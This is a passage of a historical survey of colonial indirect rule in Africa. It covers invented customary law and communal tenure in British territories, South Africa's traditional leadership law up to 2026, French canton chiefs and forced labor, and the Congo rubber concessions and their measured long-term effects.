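Officials and older men formed the same alliance farther north, without a code. Martin Chanock's *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985) traces it through the courts of Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland, now Zambia and Malawi. In the first years of British rule, officers there liked to think they were rescuing African women from tyranny. They freed women held as slaves or as security for debts, and were fairly willing to grant divorces. Chiefs and husbands complained that they had lost control of their wives.

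Labor migration made the quarrel worse. Young men left for the mines of southern Africa, often for years. Some of the wives they left behind found other partners, and some women moved to the towns themselves. Sons with wages could pay their own bridewealth without waiting for their fathers' help, so older men looked for other ways to keep control of them. By the 1920s officials had begun to worry that village society was breaking down, and they now wanted the chiefs' help to preserve it. McClendon describes the same change of mind in Natal, where household heads fought their migrant sons over wages and cattle.

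Northern Rhodesia gave chiefs' courts legal standing around 1930, and Nyasaland followed in 1933. Most civil cases in Nyasaland's chiefs' courts concerned marriage. Chiefs assured officials that custom had always punished adultery severely, and their courts fined or jailed adulterers and sent runaway wives home. In many communities in both territories, a husband had traditionally moved to his wife's village, where her brothers had more say over her children than he did. For women in these communities, a "customary" rule that put a wife under her husband's authority could be new.

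Chanock argues that men who were losing control under colonial conditions described the past they would have preferred, and that the courts enforced this description as ancient law. He does not claim that chiefs made up the law from nothing. Women also used the courts, especially to get divorces, so the outcome was less one-sided than the chiefs wanted.

### How land became "communal"

The anthropologist Elizabeth Colson, who worked for many years among the Tonga of Northern Rhodesia, made a similar argument about land in 1971. In much of Africa, a family that cleared a field had a claim to it that neighbors respected and children could inherit. Anyone the community accepted could take up uncleared land without needing a chief to allot it. But colonial officials assumed that every piece of land must have an owner. When they found no individual with anything like a deed, they mistook the chief's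 political authority over an area for a kind of ownership on behalf of the tribe. They called the result communal tenure and regarded it as traditional.

The doctrine replaced families' strong claims to land with a right to use it that came from the chief. It also put him in charge of allocating vacant land, which gave him new power over young men who wanted to start a household. Women usually got fields only through a husband or male relative.

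Chanock later stressed how convenient this was for governments. If no African owned land individually, the state could give it to settlers or a company without buying anyone out. Refusing Africans individual title also meant they could not mortgage or sell their fields. Officials described this as protection against landlessness, and some meant it, but it also kept African farmers from borrowing to compete with white ones.

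In Nyasaland, British government lawyers held that declaring a protectorate gave the Crown the right to dispose of the protectorate's land. By 1913 African reserves covered 6.6 million of its 22.3 million acres. A 1916 ordinance recognized the reserves as land held in trust for the African communities but did not give the communities the power to administer it. Chiefs distributed the land in practice, and after 1933 they formally controlled most of it as native authorities. They received only 2 pence of every 6 shillings of hut tax, less than 3 percent, so rent from European tobacco growers was valuable to the chiefs who could get it.

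South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying or renting land from whites outside the reserves, which covered about 7 percent of the country. Inside the reserves, the state generally held the title, and a family had at most permission to occupy its plot. McClendon calls the act ineffective in the short run on Natal's white-owned farms, where many African tenants stayed on, but it gave landowners more leverage over them in later decades.

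### Did colonial officials invent tradition?

Terence Ranger, a historian of Zimbabwe, made the best-known version of this kind of argument in a 1983 essay on "the invention of tradition" in colonial Africa. He argued that colonial codification had invented most of what officials called customary law, land rights and political structures. In his account, precolonial custom had been loose and people had belonged to several overlapping groups, but Europeans believed they were respecting age-old practice. The new rigidity favoured elders over the young, men over women, chiefs over commoners, and long-settled families over newcomers.

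Some of the invention was European pageantry. The Wilson Quarterly's *Black Man's Burden* argues that the British could readily connect their system of government to African ones only through monarchy. They thought Africa had dozens of rudimentary kings, so they emphasized the imperial crown even more there than in Britain or India. Natal's supreme chief fits this account well, since the governor took the place of a king.

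In *Neo-Traditionalism and the Limits of Invention in British Colonial Africa* (2003), Thomas Spear surveyed twenty years of such work and argued that it often exaggerated how much colonial governments could manipulate African institutions. Governments needed chiefs whom people accepted, and chiefs kept that acceptance only by looking after their communities. People also went on reinterpreting the past in light of the present, as they always had, so officials could not get them to believe in just any custom. In Spear's view, depending on African institutions often limited colonial power as much as it strengthened it.

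Ranger had already partly come to this view. In a 1993 essay he wrote that the word "invention" implied a single act by Europeans and gave too little weight to the Africans who argued over custom for decades afterward. He now preferred the word "imagined".

The case of the warrant chiefs of southeastern Nigeria, against whom women rose in 1929, supports Spear's argument, because officials there invented an office that people never accepted. The Estcourt twins case supports both sides. Kula, his witnesses and his chief were reinterpreting custom just as Spear describes, but the final decision lay with a court that had a printed Code and a different theory of custom. How far a colonial state could fix tradition probably depended on who heard the final appeal. Village practice could stay flexible as long as people kept their disputes away from the white courts, but they often thought cattle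 and land worth a lawsuit.

### Chiefs under segregation and apartheid

The Union of South Africa, which absorbed Natal in 1910, extended Natal's methods to much of the rest of the country. The Native Administration Act of 1927 made the governor-general supreme chief and placed white officials, called native commissioners, under him, with government-appointed chiefs below them. Many of these chiefs also had a hereditary claim. The act allowed the government to change the Natal Code by proclamation, without Parliament, and it did so in 1932, 1967 and 1987.

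Fear explains much of the timing. In the late 1920s the Industrial and Commercial Workers Union signed up tens of thousands of Africans in the countryside by promising land and fair wages. Segregationists warned that the alternative to "communalism" under the chiefs was communism. They hoped that chiefs and customary law would tie Africans to the reserves and keep the young obedient.

The apartheid government, which took office in 1948, gave chiefs more to do. Its Bantu Authorities Act of 1951 set up tribal authorities under chiefs, with regional and territorial authorities above them, and abolished an advisory council to which Africans had elected some members. The state approved the chiefs, paid them and could depose them. These authorities grew into the governments of ten ethnic homelands, or bantustans, and apartheid law later made every black South African a citizen of one. Mamdani treats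 apartheid as a late form of indirect rule. In Pondoland, in the eastern Cape, villagers rebelled in 1960 and burned the homes of chiefs who supported the new authorities. Police killed eleven people at a meeting of the rebels on Ngquza Hill.

A homeland government could still differ from Pretoria on custom. KwaZulu, the Zulu homeland, issued its own version of the Natal Code in 1981, with some improvements for women. Its 1985 revision allowed adult citizens to marry by custom without a guardian's consent. The older Code stayed in force in the rest of Natal. When the two territories became one province in 1994, both codes continued, so people in the same province lived under different versions of Zulu law.

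### Daughters, widows and a woman chief

South Africa's 1996 constitution recognizes traditional leaders and customary law but subordinates both to its bill of rights. A 1998 act removed the husband's legal power over his wife from the two codes. The Constitutional Court ended primogeniture in 2004, in a case that Nontupheko Bhe had brought for her two young daughters. Their father had died in Cape Town in 2002. Under the rules of the 1927 act, the girls' paternal grandfather was the sole heir, and he planned to sell their home to pay for the funeral.

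The court struck down those rules and the principle of male primogeniture in customary inheritance. The judges distinguished official customary law, the version in statutes and textbooks, from living customary law, which communities actually practice, and observed that the official version had often distorted custom. The majority's remedy was to put these estates under the ordinary inheritance law until Parliament acted, because developing custom case by case would have been slow and left families uncertain. Justice Sandile Ngcobo would have preferred to adapt the customary rule so that the eldest daughter could succeed as well as the eldest son.

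In 2008 the court returned to questions from the Estcourt case in two judgments. In one, Elizabeth Gumede, who was divorcing, challenged the rule in the codes that the family head owned all the family property, and the court struck it down. Chief Peni had attributed that rule to Shepstone. The other concerned the Valoyi people in Limpopo, whose royal family had decided to make Philia Shilubana chief, although custom had excluded her from succeeding her father because she was a woman. A male cousin objected that this broke with tradition. The court upheld the decision, reasoning that a community's authorities may develop their own custom, whereas in 1929 a practice had been rejected because it was new.

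### A leadership law under a suspended judgment

Statutes on chiefs have changed less. A 2003 act turned the apartheid-era tribal authorities into traditional councils, mostly within their old boundaries, though it required some elected members and a share of women. BusinessLIVE's *Traditional Governance* (2017), an opinion article, accused the act of restricting 17 million people in the former bantustans to second-class citizenship. Parliament prepared a replacement that would also recognize leaders of the Khoi-San, the descendants of southern Africa's early herders and hunter-gatherers. Daily Maverick reported that a panel led by former president Kgalema Motlanthe advised withdrawing the bill because of its effects on inequality and land rights. Parliament passed it anyway as the Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act of 2019.

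The Constitutional Court declared the act invalid on May 30, 2023. The judges unanimously found that Parliament had "overwhelmingly failed in facilitating public participation" (quoted in Broughton 2023, *Not enough public participation*). According to Daily Maverick's *Major victory*, officials announced the hearings late, held them far from rural communities, and provided copies of the bill only in English or not at all. They also advertised the bill as if it affected only the Khoi-San, and at some hearings traditional leaders did most of the talking. The court ruled on procedure, so it did not decide whether the powers the act gave to chiefs were lawful.

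The Constitutional Court of South Africa suspended its 2023 order for two years so that Parliament could pass a proper law. In May 2025, in *Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs v Speaker of National Assembly*, it extended the suspension by two years, until May 29, 2027. The government's excuses did not fully satisfy the judges, who saw an apparent "lack of political motivation". But several of the rural activists and groups that had won the 2023 case reluctantly supported the extension. They argued that if the act lapsed, appointments under it could become void and the Khoi-San would have no law that recognized their leaders.

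In November 2024 the government published a draft replacement for the old act, which African Law Matters' *In peril* called nearly identical to the original and a threat to informal land rights. The government introduced a revised version in April 2026. Under the Parliament of South Africa's *Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2026), the president recognizes kings and queens and can withdraw that recognition, while provincial premiers do the same for lower-ranking leaders. A royal family normally chooses the successor to a hereditary post. The state therefore keeps the final say over who holds office, as Shepstone's government did, but it now needs stated grounds and is subject to the courts.

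The bill defines customary law as rules that have evolved "organically" and that members of a community accept, and it requires communities to adapt those rules to the bill of rights. Yet communities that want a kingship must submit their law of succession in writing, along with family trees. This requirement is meant to settle succession disputes and may well help. But unless communities can easily revise the text, it could also give one faction's account of custom the same advantage that the Natal Code gave to primogeniture.

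Leaving a chief's jurisdiction is harder for some people than for others. The bill requires a Khoi-San community applying for recognition to list its members, each of whom must have signed to confirm belonging to it. Other traditional communities don't need such a list but must occupy a particular area. A whole community can apply to end its recognition, but a premier decides whether to approve the application.

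In March the parliamentary committee heard that the draft bill would require women to make up half of leadership structures, according to a statement from the Parliament of South Africa. The committee also sent back a plan for public hearings because it did not do enough to reach Khoi-San communities, according to a May statement (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). Members complained that the bill ignored land and mineral rights, and one had earlier asked how he could be a king or queen without any land. The department replied that land and mineral rights belonged to other ministries.

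Much of the former reserve land still belongs to the state or a trust. In KwaZulu-Natal, a law passed just before the 1994 election transferred about 2.8 million hectares to the Ingonyama Trust, with the Zulu king as sole trustee. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the trust had acted unlawfully by pressing residents to sign leases and pay rent for family plots they already had customary rights to.

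The committee took written comments on the leadership bill until August 14, 2026, according to Acts Online's *Traditional & Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2026), and the bill appears to still be before Parliament. In late November four state watchdogs, including the Human Rights Commission, held a conference on women traditional leaders and communal land. SAnews' *Four Chapter 9 institutions convene conference on women traditional leaders* (2026) reported that women still faced systemic discrimination in traditional leadership. The 2019 act, which the country's highest court has found invalid, remains in force for now, and chiefs continue to hold office under it.

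## Canton chiefs, head tax and forced labor in French Africa

France also governed most of its African empire through chiefs, but it gave them no native treasuries and, in most places, no courts. Each chief collected a head tax and supplied workers and soldiers for a French officer who could have him dismissed. The law thesis *Le Protectorat en Afrique occidentale française et les chefs indigènes* (Forgeron, 1920) took its motto from Napoleon's instructions to a general in Egypt: France could not expect to influence foreign peoples directly, so it needed intermediaries.

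### From district commander to village chief

Most French colonies south of the Sahara belonged to one of two federations, French West Africa and French Equatorial Africa. French West Africa had eight colonies and about 13 million people in 1920. A governor-general in Dakar headed the federation, and each colony had a lieutenant governor. The most important official below them was the district commander (*commandant de cercle*), a Frenchman who oversaw taxes, recruitment, roads, schools and local justice. His district contained several cantons, each under an African canton chief, and each village had its own chief.

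Governor-General Joost Van Vollenhoven set out the doctrine in a 1917 circular, writing that chiefs had "no power of their own of any kind" because a district had only one authority, the French one. *Indirect Rule* (Crowder 1964), which quotes this passage, describes the canton as an administrative unit that often cut across older political boundaries. In the Futa Jallon highlands of Guinea, officials deliberately broke up the old units and divided the chiefs' authority.

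An order from the 1930s for French Equatorial Africa set out who could become a canton chief. Officials were to prefer descendants of old ruling families, but they could also choose notables who had served France, canton chiefs with four years of satisfactory work, long-serving soldiers, and government clerks or interpreters. Crowder writes that loyalty or education usually counted for more than custom, so the stated preference for old families may not have meant much. The order also let officials reprimand a chief, withhold or cut his salary, suspend him or dismiss him. It gave villagers no part in choosing or disciplining chiefs. When the French imposed a chief in Ivory Coast, the people under him often secretly elected a "real" one.

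Officials knew that a chief without local standing was less useful to them. The American Historical Association's *The French Argument for Direct Rule* reprints a passage in which the colonial administrator Robert Delavignette described "mutually contradictory necessities". The French wanted a canton chief to keep his native character but also to work like a member of their own staff.

### What a canton had to deliver

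The head tax was a fixed sum per person, so a poor farmer owed as much as a rich trader in the same district. It applied to women as well as men, and in the early years to children as young as 8. The district commander proposed the rate each year and the lieutenant governor approved it. *Enforcing Colonial Rule* (Cogneau and Mo, 2024) reports that most early tax rolls gave only an estimated number of taxpayers for each village and the name of its chief, who had to bring in the total. Chiefs received a salary worth about 2 percent of the head tax on average, plus a share of what they collected worth slightly more than 4 percent. In Northern Nigeria, by contrast, most emirs kept 70 percent for their native authorities, though that money also paid for local government.

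A decree of November 1912 required healthy adult men in French West Africa to work on public projects without pay for a set number of days a year. French Equatorial Africa followed in 1915. Officials called this labor tax *prestations*. The men mainly built and repaired roads and telegraph lines, in principle within five kilometers of home and outside the busy farming seasons. Europeans and a few French-educated Africans could pay instead of working. According to *Financing the African Colonial State* (van Waijenburg 2015), buying out a day in Dahomey, now Benin, cost about half an unskilled worker's daily wage. Officials let more people buy out in the 1920s, but few Africans did.

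Chiefs also had to supply workers for railways and other large projects, which needed men for six months to a year, often far from home. The men earned wages, but the state set them too low to attract volunteers. Planters and mining companies also pressed officials for recruits. A chief could spare the sons of influential families and send slaves or their descendants instead.

Chiefs also supplied men for the army. During the First World War, they picked recruits directly. More than 25,000 West African soldiers died on the French front. After 1920, Paris set a yearly total of recruits for French West Africa, which governors divided among the colonies and districts. Chiefs helped the district commander list the eligible young men. After a medical examination, officials drew lots among the fit men who had not volunteered. Those selected served for three years. The rest became reservists, and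 officials put some of them to work in labor brigades.

Officials also ordered villages to grow cotton and other crops for sale. This work kept farmers at home but left them less time to grow food.

### One canton's quota

A hypothetical canton of 10,000 people illustrates how these demands added up. Of these people, 6,000 are old enough to owe the head tax and 2,000 are healthy adult men. The tax rate and labor days are averages for French West Africa, though from different years.

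| Demand | Calculation | Yearly quota |
|---|---|---|
| Head tax | 6,000 people × 16 francs | 96,000 francs |
| Unpaid labor | 2,000 men × 8.5 days | 17,000 days |
| Soldiers | 90 men aged 20 × 10 percent at most | up to 9 recruits |

If the chiefs collect 85 percent of the head tax, the canton pays 81,600 francs. The canton chief and all the village chiefs together receive about 4,900 francs of that. At an assumed wage of 3 francs a day, a family with three taxpayers needs 16 days of paid work to cover its 48 francs, on top of the father's 8.5 days on the roads. At the same wage, the canton's unpaid labor is worth 51,000 francs, more than half the head tax.

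The quota did not necessarily fall when people died or left. Mahmood Mamdani, whom van Waijenburg quotes, writes that officials counted the registered population and that those present had to work the days of the absent and the dead. If 200 of the canton's 2,000 men have died or moved away, the other 1,800 must each work about 9.4 days.

Even that may be far too low. According to an account from 1935, most men in French West Africa really did thirty to forty long days of forced labor a year, when the official average was about eight. At 30 days, the hypothetical canton would supply 60,000 days of work, worth nearly twice its head tax.

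### Punishment without trial

Officials enforced these demands through the *indigénat*, a disciplinary code for colonial subjects, which meant nearly all Africans without French citizenship. A district commander could punish a subject without trial for refusing to pay tax or do his labor days, among other offenses. The usual penalty was a fine or a short prison term. The commander, who had often set the quota himself, decided who had failed to meet it. The political scientist Crawford Young described officials' early power under the code as "unrestricted arbitrary authority", limited only by what they could enforce.

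Most chiefs had no comparable judicial power. A French administrator heard cases under customary law, advised by two local notables. A villager with a complaint against a canton chief therefore had to take it to the officer whose orders the chief was carrying out. Many people left instead. Men from Ivory Coast and Upper Volta, for example, crossed into the British Gold Coast to avoid the army.

### How much the unpaid labor was worth

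Colonial budgets did not count unpaid labor as revenue, so they understate what these governments took from their subjects. Van Waijenburg estimated what it would have cost to hire the men:

labor tax as a share of the budget = (liable men × days per man × daily wage) ÷ government revenue

She assumed that one-fifth of the population was liable, and used the official number of days and the wages that colonial governments paid unskilled workers. The table gives her results for six of fifteen colonies.

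| Colony | 1913 or 1915 | 1920 | 1929 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oubangui-Chari (now Central African Republic) | 142% | 58% | 16% | 41% |
| Chad | 97% | 31% | 29% | 51% |
| Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) | no data | 97% | 38% | 32% |
| Ivory Coast | 50% | 24% | 11% | 21% |
| Dahomey | 21% | 14% | 18% | 47% |
| Madagascar | 12% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

The shares generally fell as cash revenue grew, but in nine of the fifteen colonies they were higher in 1934, during the Great Depression, than in 1929.

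The 2015 working paper states that labor was at first usually worth far more than all reported revenue, but its table shows this only for Oubangui-Chari. The published version, *Financing the African Colonial State* (2018), claims only that labor taxes were the largest part of most early colonial budgets.

The estimates are more likely too low than too high. Some men deserted (around 10 percent, by some accounts) or worked slowly, but the official figures leave out a great deal of extra work. In 1914 an official in Ivory Coast reported that some men had worked on his roads for several months in a row, while their fields went untended and famine spread. In the late 1930s Marcel de Coppet, the new governor-general, toured French West Africa and saw violations "constantly and everywhere". Women and children were working, and men were walking long distances to sites without getting credit for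 the time.

### Did officials get what they asked for?

Some scholars describe colonial governments in Africa as despotic and others as cheap and weak. Cogneau and Mo tested these views with district records from six colonies in French West Africa between 1919 and 1949. On average, districts filled 99.4 percent of their army recruitment targets. About 19 percent of the listed men failed to appear, and only 23 percent of those examined were judged fit, but the targets were low enough for officials to fill them.

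The collection rate for the head tax is the amount collected divided by what everyone liable should have paid. The average district reached 85 percent, and Dahomey had the lowest rate of the six colonies, at 66 percent. Reliable population figures do not exist, so these results depend on a demographic model. In Guinea and Upper Volta the rate sometimes exceeded 100 percent, perhaps because officials had overestimated the number of villagers and demanded too much from the chiefs. A high rate does not show that most people paid their own share, let alone willingly. A chief who owed a fixed total could make up a shortfall by taking more from the people he could reach.

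Large tax increases provoked protests. A 10 percent rise raised the chance of a tax protest in a district by about 1 percentage point, compared with an average chance of 8 percent. The estimate is less certain when districts are compared only with others in the same colony and year. In 1933, more than a fifth of districts had tax protests, and governors then largely stopped raising the tax for a few years. But Cogneau and Mo found no sign that officials adjusted district rates when crop prices changed or after a severe drought in 1938, so chiefs had to collect the same tax from people who were less able to pay it.

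### The Congo-Océan railway and abolition in 1946

The Congo-Océan railway runs 311 miles from Brazzaville, on the Congo River, to the Atlantic port of Pointe-Noire. The French built it between 1922 and 1934, mostly with forced labor. They recruited about 127,000 workers, and more than 14,000 of them died. The men worked in swamps, dense forest and mountains, where disease, rockfalls and mudslides killed many. Until the early 1930s they got little food or medical care for such heavy work. Officials particularly wanted Sara men from southern Chad, whom they considered docile. Recruiting so far away was expensive, but colonial governments knew that men far from home found it harder to escape.

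By then foreign criticism of forced labor was growing, partly because of the earlier killings under company rule in the Congo Free State. In 1930 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention that banned forced labor for private employers and limited its use by governments. Britain ratified it almost at once, but France waited until 1937 and continued to evade it afterward. All the colonial powers used more forced labor during the Second World War.

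France abolished both the *indigénat* and forced labor in 1946. The law against forced labor is named after Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a canton chief and planter who represented Ivory Coast in the French assembly. African planters resented forced labor because it sent workers to their European competitors. Canton chiefs stayed in office and still collected taxes, but no longer had to supply forced workers.

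### Deschamps and Crowder on French and British rule

Hubert Deschamps, a former French colonial governor, argued in a 1963 lecture that French and British administration had been very similar in practice because both relied on chiefs. The only real difference, he said, was that the French had not tried to modernize old African states or create new ones where none existed.

Crowder replied that the British and French systems differed in kind. A British native authority usually governed a unit that had existed before colonial rule, and the British officer was supposed to advise it, whereas a French canton chief took orders. In Kano, the British officer called on the emir when they had business to discuss. At Ketu in Dahomey, a friend of Crowder found the king, one of the highest-ranking Yoruba rulers, waiting outside a French official's office. When the friend mentioned this, the official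 asked whether the king was there for a telling-off, and kept him waiting.

Crowder traces the contrast largely to beliefs about civilization. France had given up its official policy of assimilation, which aimed to turn Africans into French citizens, but many of its officers still believed in it. They sometimes moved to another colony every two years, which left little time to learn a language. British officers stayed longer, and their promotion depended partly on learning local languages. When Guinea's government proposed abolishing the canton chiefs in 1957, only four of 22 French district commanders thought the chiefs still had a useful role. The abolition met little protest.

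This argument relies too heavily on Northern Nigeria as the model of British rule. The warrant chiefs of southeastern Nigeria were much closer to canton chiefs, since officials created their office and could take it away. France also left some power to the Mossi kings of Upper Volta and the emirs of northern Cameroon. In 1900 it still had a client king on the Niger, Mademba Sèye of Sansanding, whom officials had placed under house arrest while they investigated allegations of extortion, rape and murder. Roberts (2022) uses his case to reexamine the debate over indirect rule in French and British West Africa.

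The two systems still differed, despite exceptions on both sides. France ended old ruling lines far more often than Britain did, and Crowder has the better case on the chiefs' legal position. A villager picked by a chief for road work might not have noticed much difference, except that the French kept demanding such work for longer.

### Trust in chiefs on two sides of a border

Britain and France captured Cameroon from Germany in the First World War and divided it in 1916. Britain ran its part together with Nigeria, through native authorities. In 1961 the southern part of the British zone joined the former French colony, so the old boundary now runs through a single country.

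In *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust*, Gueyap Kounga (2026) used surveys of 454 people living within 100 kilometers of this line and found that those on the formerly British side were 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to trust traditional leaders. Gueyap Kounga suggests that the French made chiefs collect taxes and recruit forced workers, and that families passed down the resulting distrust. French destruction of the chieftaincy cannot fully explain the gap, because much of the line runs through the Grassfields, a region with strong chiefdoms on both sides. The wider survey of 31 countries fits Gueyap Kounga's explanation, since 51 percent of people in former British colonies had contacted a traditional leader in the past year, compared with 19 percent in former French ones. As in Sierra Leone, however, trust in a chief may reflect dependence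 on him rather than consent to his rule.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of forced labor from the effects of other differences between the two sides. They had different school languages and legal traditions, and the English-speaking regions have been a political minority since 1961. In the two French-speaking regions in the sample, rebels attacked chiefs during an insurgency in the 1950s and 1960s. Some people have also moved across the line since colonial times, perhaps partly because of their views on traditional authority. The sample is small, and the 26-point estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation ignores influences that people in the same region tend to share.

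The timing of the surveys may matter most. One of the two rounds took place in 2018, after protests in the English-speaking regions had turned into armed conflict. The conflict could have increased people's trust in local chiefs as they lost faith in the national government. The other round came before the crisis, so analyzing it separately would show whether the gap already existed. Gueyap Kounga calls this check essential but has not yet reported its results.

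## Chiefs, rubber and compulsory cotton in the Congo

The Congo Free State, across the Congo River from French Equatorial Africa, belonged to Leopold II, king of the Belgians, who ruled it personally from 1885 until Belgium took it over in 1908. He leased the richest rubber forests to private companies, whose agents forced villages to deliver rubber and jailed, killed or replaced chiefs who would not help. Belgium later turned chiefs into officials and paid them for making their people grow cotton.

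### Land decrees and rubber companies

European governments had accepted Leopold's claim to the Congo on the understanding that it would stay open to free trade. Holding the territory cost far more than it earned, and in 1891 and 1892 he declared the land and its raw materials state property. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, explains that the legal theory behind this treated the land as vacant. Officials also defined forced labor as a tax, since most Africans had no money to pay one. Together, these ideas allowed the state to claim the rubber and make people collect it.

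Demand for rubber soared after the invention of the pneumatic tire. In 1892 Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the exclusive right to exploit the forests of two river basins in the north. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), describe how the companies worked. One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and set each man a quota of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. The rubber came from wild vines, and men around Baringa spent about ten days of every fourteen in the forest looking for it.

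A man who met his quota all year delivered 104 kilograms. By 1898 rubber was selling for more than 10 francs a kilo, while Lowes and Montero estimate that it cost the companies about 1.35 francs. His rubber for the year was therefore worth more than 1,040 francs and cost the company about 140. Leopold held a majority stake in both companies, and the European agents earned more when their posts produced more.

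Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages nearby. Most came from other parts of the Congo, because the companies wanted men willing to use violence against the villagers. Sentries whipped or killed men who did not bring enough rubber, and held their relatives hostage until it arrived. Soldiers had to produce a severed human hand for each bullet they used, to prove that they had not wasted it.

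Each chief was held responsible for his whole village. Forty-four chiefs from the villages around a single post were in jail in July 1902. The companies also blamed chiefs when people moved away without filling their quotas, so chiefs had a reason to stop them from leaving.

In many villages the head sentry, or *kapita*, took over most of the chief's power. He recruited eight to ten bodyguards and humiliated the heads of local lineages, for instance by making them carry rubbish alongside slaves. Some kapitas took these men's wives and daughters and began to settle disputes in their place. In Lingala, a major language of the region, *kapita* now means "chief".

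Lowes and Montero call this indirect rule, and the term is fair for a village whose own chief stayed on and enforced the quota. But a kapita had less local standing than a warrant chief in southeastern Nigeria, who at least came from the village he represented. Some rulers outside the rubber concessions did much better. Roes notes that the Free State relied on allied chiefs where it had few posts, and several of them kept their own armed men and considerable independence.

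In November 1903 the state limited forced labor to 40 hours a month. It also set official rates for converting hours into amounts of produce, which left agents plenty of room to demand more. Roes argues that Leopold's administration wanted to regularize the system, not reform it, since it told officials that revenue should keep rising. The companies' rule ended in 1906, mainly because the vines were exhausted and condemnation was growing in Europe.

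### The disputed death toll

Nobody knows how many people died. The best-known estimate is 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, or about half the population. Lowes and Montero repeat it from the writer Adam Hochschild and the historian Jan Vansina. That period starts five years before the Free State was founded and ends twelve years after it was abolished. The starting population is also a guess, and critics trace some of the larger totals to the explorer Henry Morton Stanley's fanciful calculations. A fall in population also reflects fewer births and people fleeing, as well as deaths.

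Skeptics also stress sleeping sickness and smallpox, which killed large numbers of people. Roes agrees that no firm total is possible but doesn't accept that the epidemics excuse the regime. Forced labor left people exhausted and badly fed, and disease spread along the state's new transport routes. The loss of population was severe and extended well beyond the rubber districts. Many historians accept a death toll in the millions, which is possible, but no one can tell from the evidence how many of those deaths rubber collection caused.

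### Villages on either side of the line

Leopold's officials knew little about the interior when they drew up the concessions. They defined Abir's territory by the basin of the Maringa and Lopori rivers and Anversoise's by the basin of the Mongala. These borders follow no ethnic or present-day political boundary. Villages just inside and just outside them should therefore have been much alike before 1892, so the concessions probably caused any sudden difference at the border today.

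Lowes and Montero looked for such differences in household surveys from 2007 and 2014, using this equation:

outcome = α + γ × inside + f(distance to border) + controls + error

Here "inside" is 1 for people who live in a former concession and 0 for everyone else. The function f fits a separate straight line on each side of the border to allow for gradual change with distance, and the controls include age and sex. The coefficient γ is the size of the jump at the border. The table shows γ for a narrow band around the border (42 to 65 kilometers, depending on the outcome) and for a band of 100 kilometers.

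| Outcome | Average within 100 km | Effect, narrow band | Effect, 100 km band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 5.1 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Can read | 47% | −19 points | −15 points |
| Wealth group, from 1 (poorest) to 5 | 2.0 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Women's height for age, percentile | 26 | −11.2 | −9.3 |
| Children's height for age, percentile | 25 | −9.0 | −8.5 |

All of these are statistically significant at the 5 percent level except the narrow-band estimate for wealth, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. Lowes and Montero also report that households inside the concessions are about 26 percent less wealthy, judging by their possessions. (Their estimate is a difference in logarithms, and converting it exactly gives 23 percent.)

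River basins might differ from their surroundings for natural reasons, so Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison for the country's other major basins. Most showed smaller gaps. Rainfall, elevation and disease risk hardly change at the concession borders. It is harder to show that people on the two sides lived similarly before the concessions, because records from that time cover only a few ethnic groups.

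Migration is the more serious worry. If the healthiest or most capable people escaped during the rubber years, their descendants now raise the averages outside the former concessions, and no records show how many left. Lowes and Montero calculate that such selective flight could explain the whole gap only if it had been very common. People outside the concessions also suffered colonial violence and forced labor, so the estimates probably understate the harm compared with no extraction at all.

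### Weaker chiefs and closer neighbors

The companies stayed only 14 years. Lowes and Montero found no sign that Belgium or the missions later invested less in the former concessions, so they looked for other explanations for the lasting gap. In 2015 they surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town just inside the old Anversoise border. Colonial officials founded Gemena in the 1920s, so nearly everyone there has a home village elsewhere, and about half of these villages lay inside a concession.

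Chiefs of villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, compared with an average of 51 percent, and more often came from a single ruling lineage. They were also responsible for fewer services, such as maintaining roads and schools and settling conflicts, though this estimate is less certain.

In the ethnographic records that Lowes and Montero use, almost all village headmen on both sides of the border had been hereditary, so the companies had few elections to abolish. Elections probably came later and spread less in the former concessions. Lowes and Montero suggest this was because colonial officials named certain lineages as the ruling ones, sometimes giving the chief a medal as proof. But officials did this in much of the Congo, so it explains the difference only if such lineages became more firmly established where the companies had been.

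The other main finding was that people from concession villages trusted others more than people from outside the concessions did, felt closer to them and agreed more strongly that income should be shared. This surprised Lowes and Montero, who had expected the violence to leave people less trusting. The experimental results are less clear. In one game, a player earned money by tapping dots on a tablet, and a second player decided how much of it to take. People from the concessions took about 5 percentage points more. Lowes and Montero read this as support for redistribution, but it could also reflect a willingness to take other people's earnings. When players divided money they had been given, the two groups were equally generous.

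In Lowes and Montero's account, people who could not rely on their chiefs learned to rely on each other. During the rubber years, men of the same age group made pacts of mutual aid. People who get help from neighbors need a good chief less, so they put less pressure on a bad one, and he stays in office. In Sierra Leone, where people under chiefs with few rivals also take part more in community life, Acemoglu and colleagues suspected that the chiefs had taken control of local groups. This explanation is less likely in Gemena, because residents live beyond their village chiefs' reach and those from the concessions did not show clearly more respect for chiefs.

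The survey cannot test the explanation directly. It shows that trust and sharing are correlated with chiefs providing less, but poverty could cause both. The most useful evidence comes from migrants' descendants. They had about as much education and income as other people in town, whichever side of the border their families came from, but those with roots in the concession were still more trusting and more in favor of sharing. The sample is small, but this suggests that something about the villages holds people back, rather than strong sharing norms by themselves.

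### Belgian rule and the new chiefdoms

Belgium's colonial charter of 1908 banned forced labor for private companies. In March 1910 the government began to phase out the rubber tax, district by district, over about two years. The 1912 budget submitted to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives cut the expected income from taxes in kind and harvested produce from 10.4 million francs to 2.9 million.

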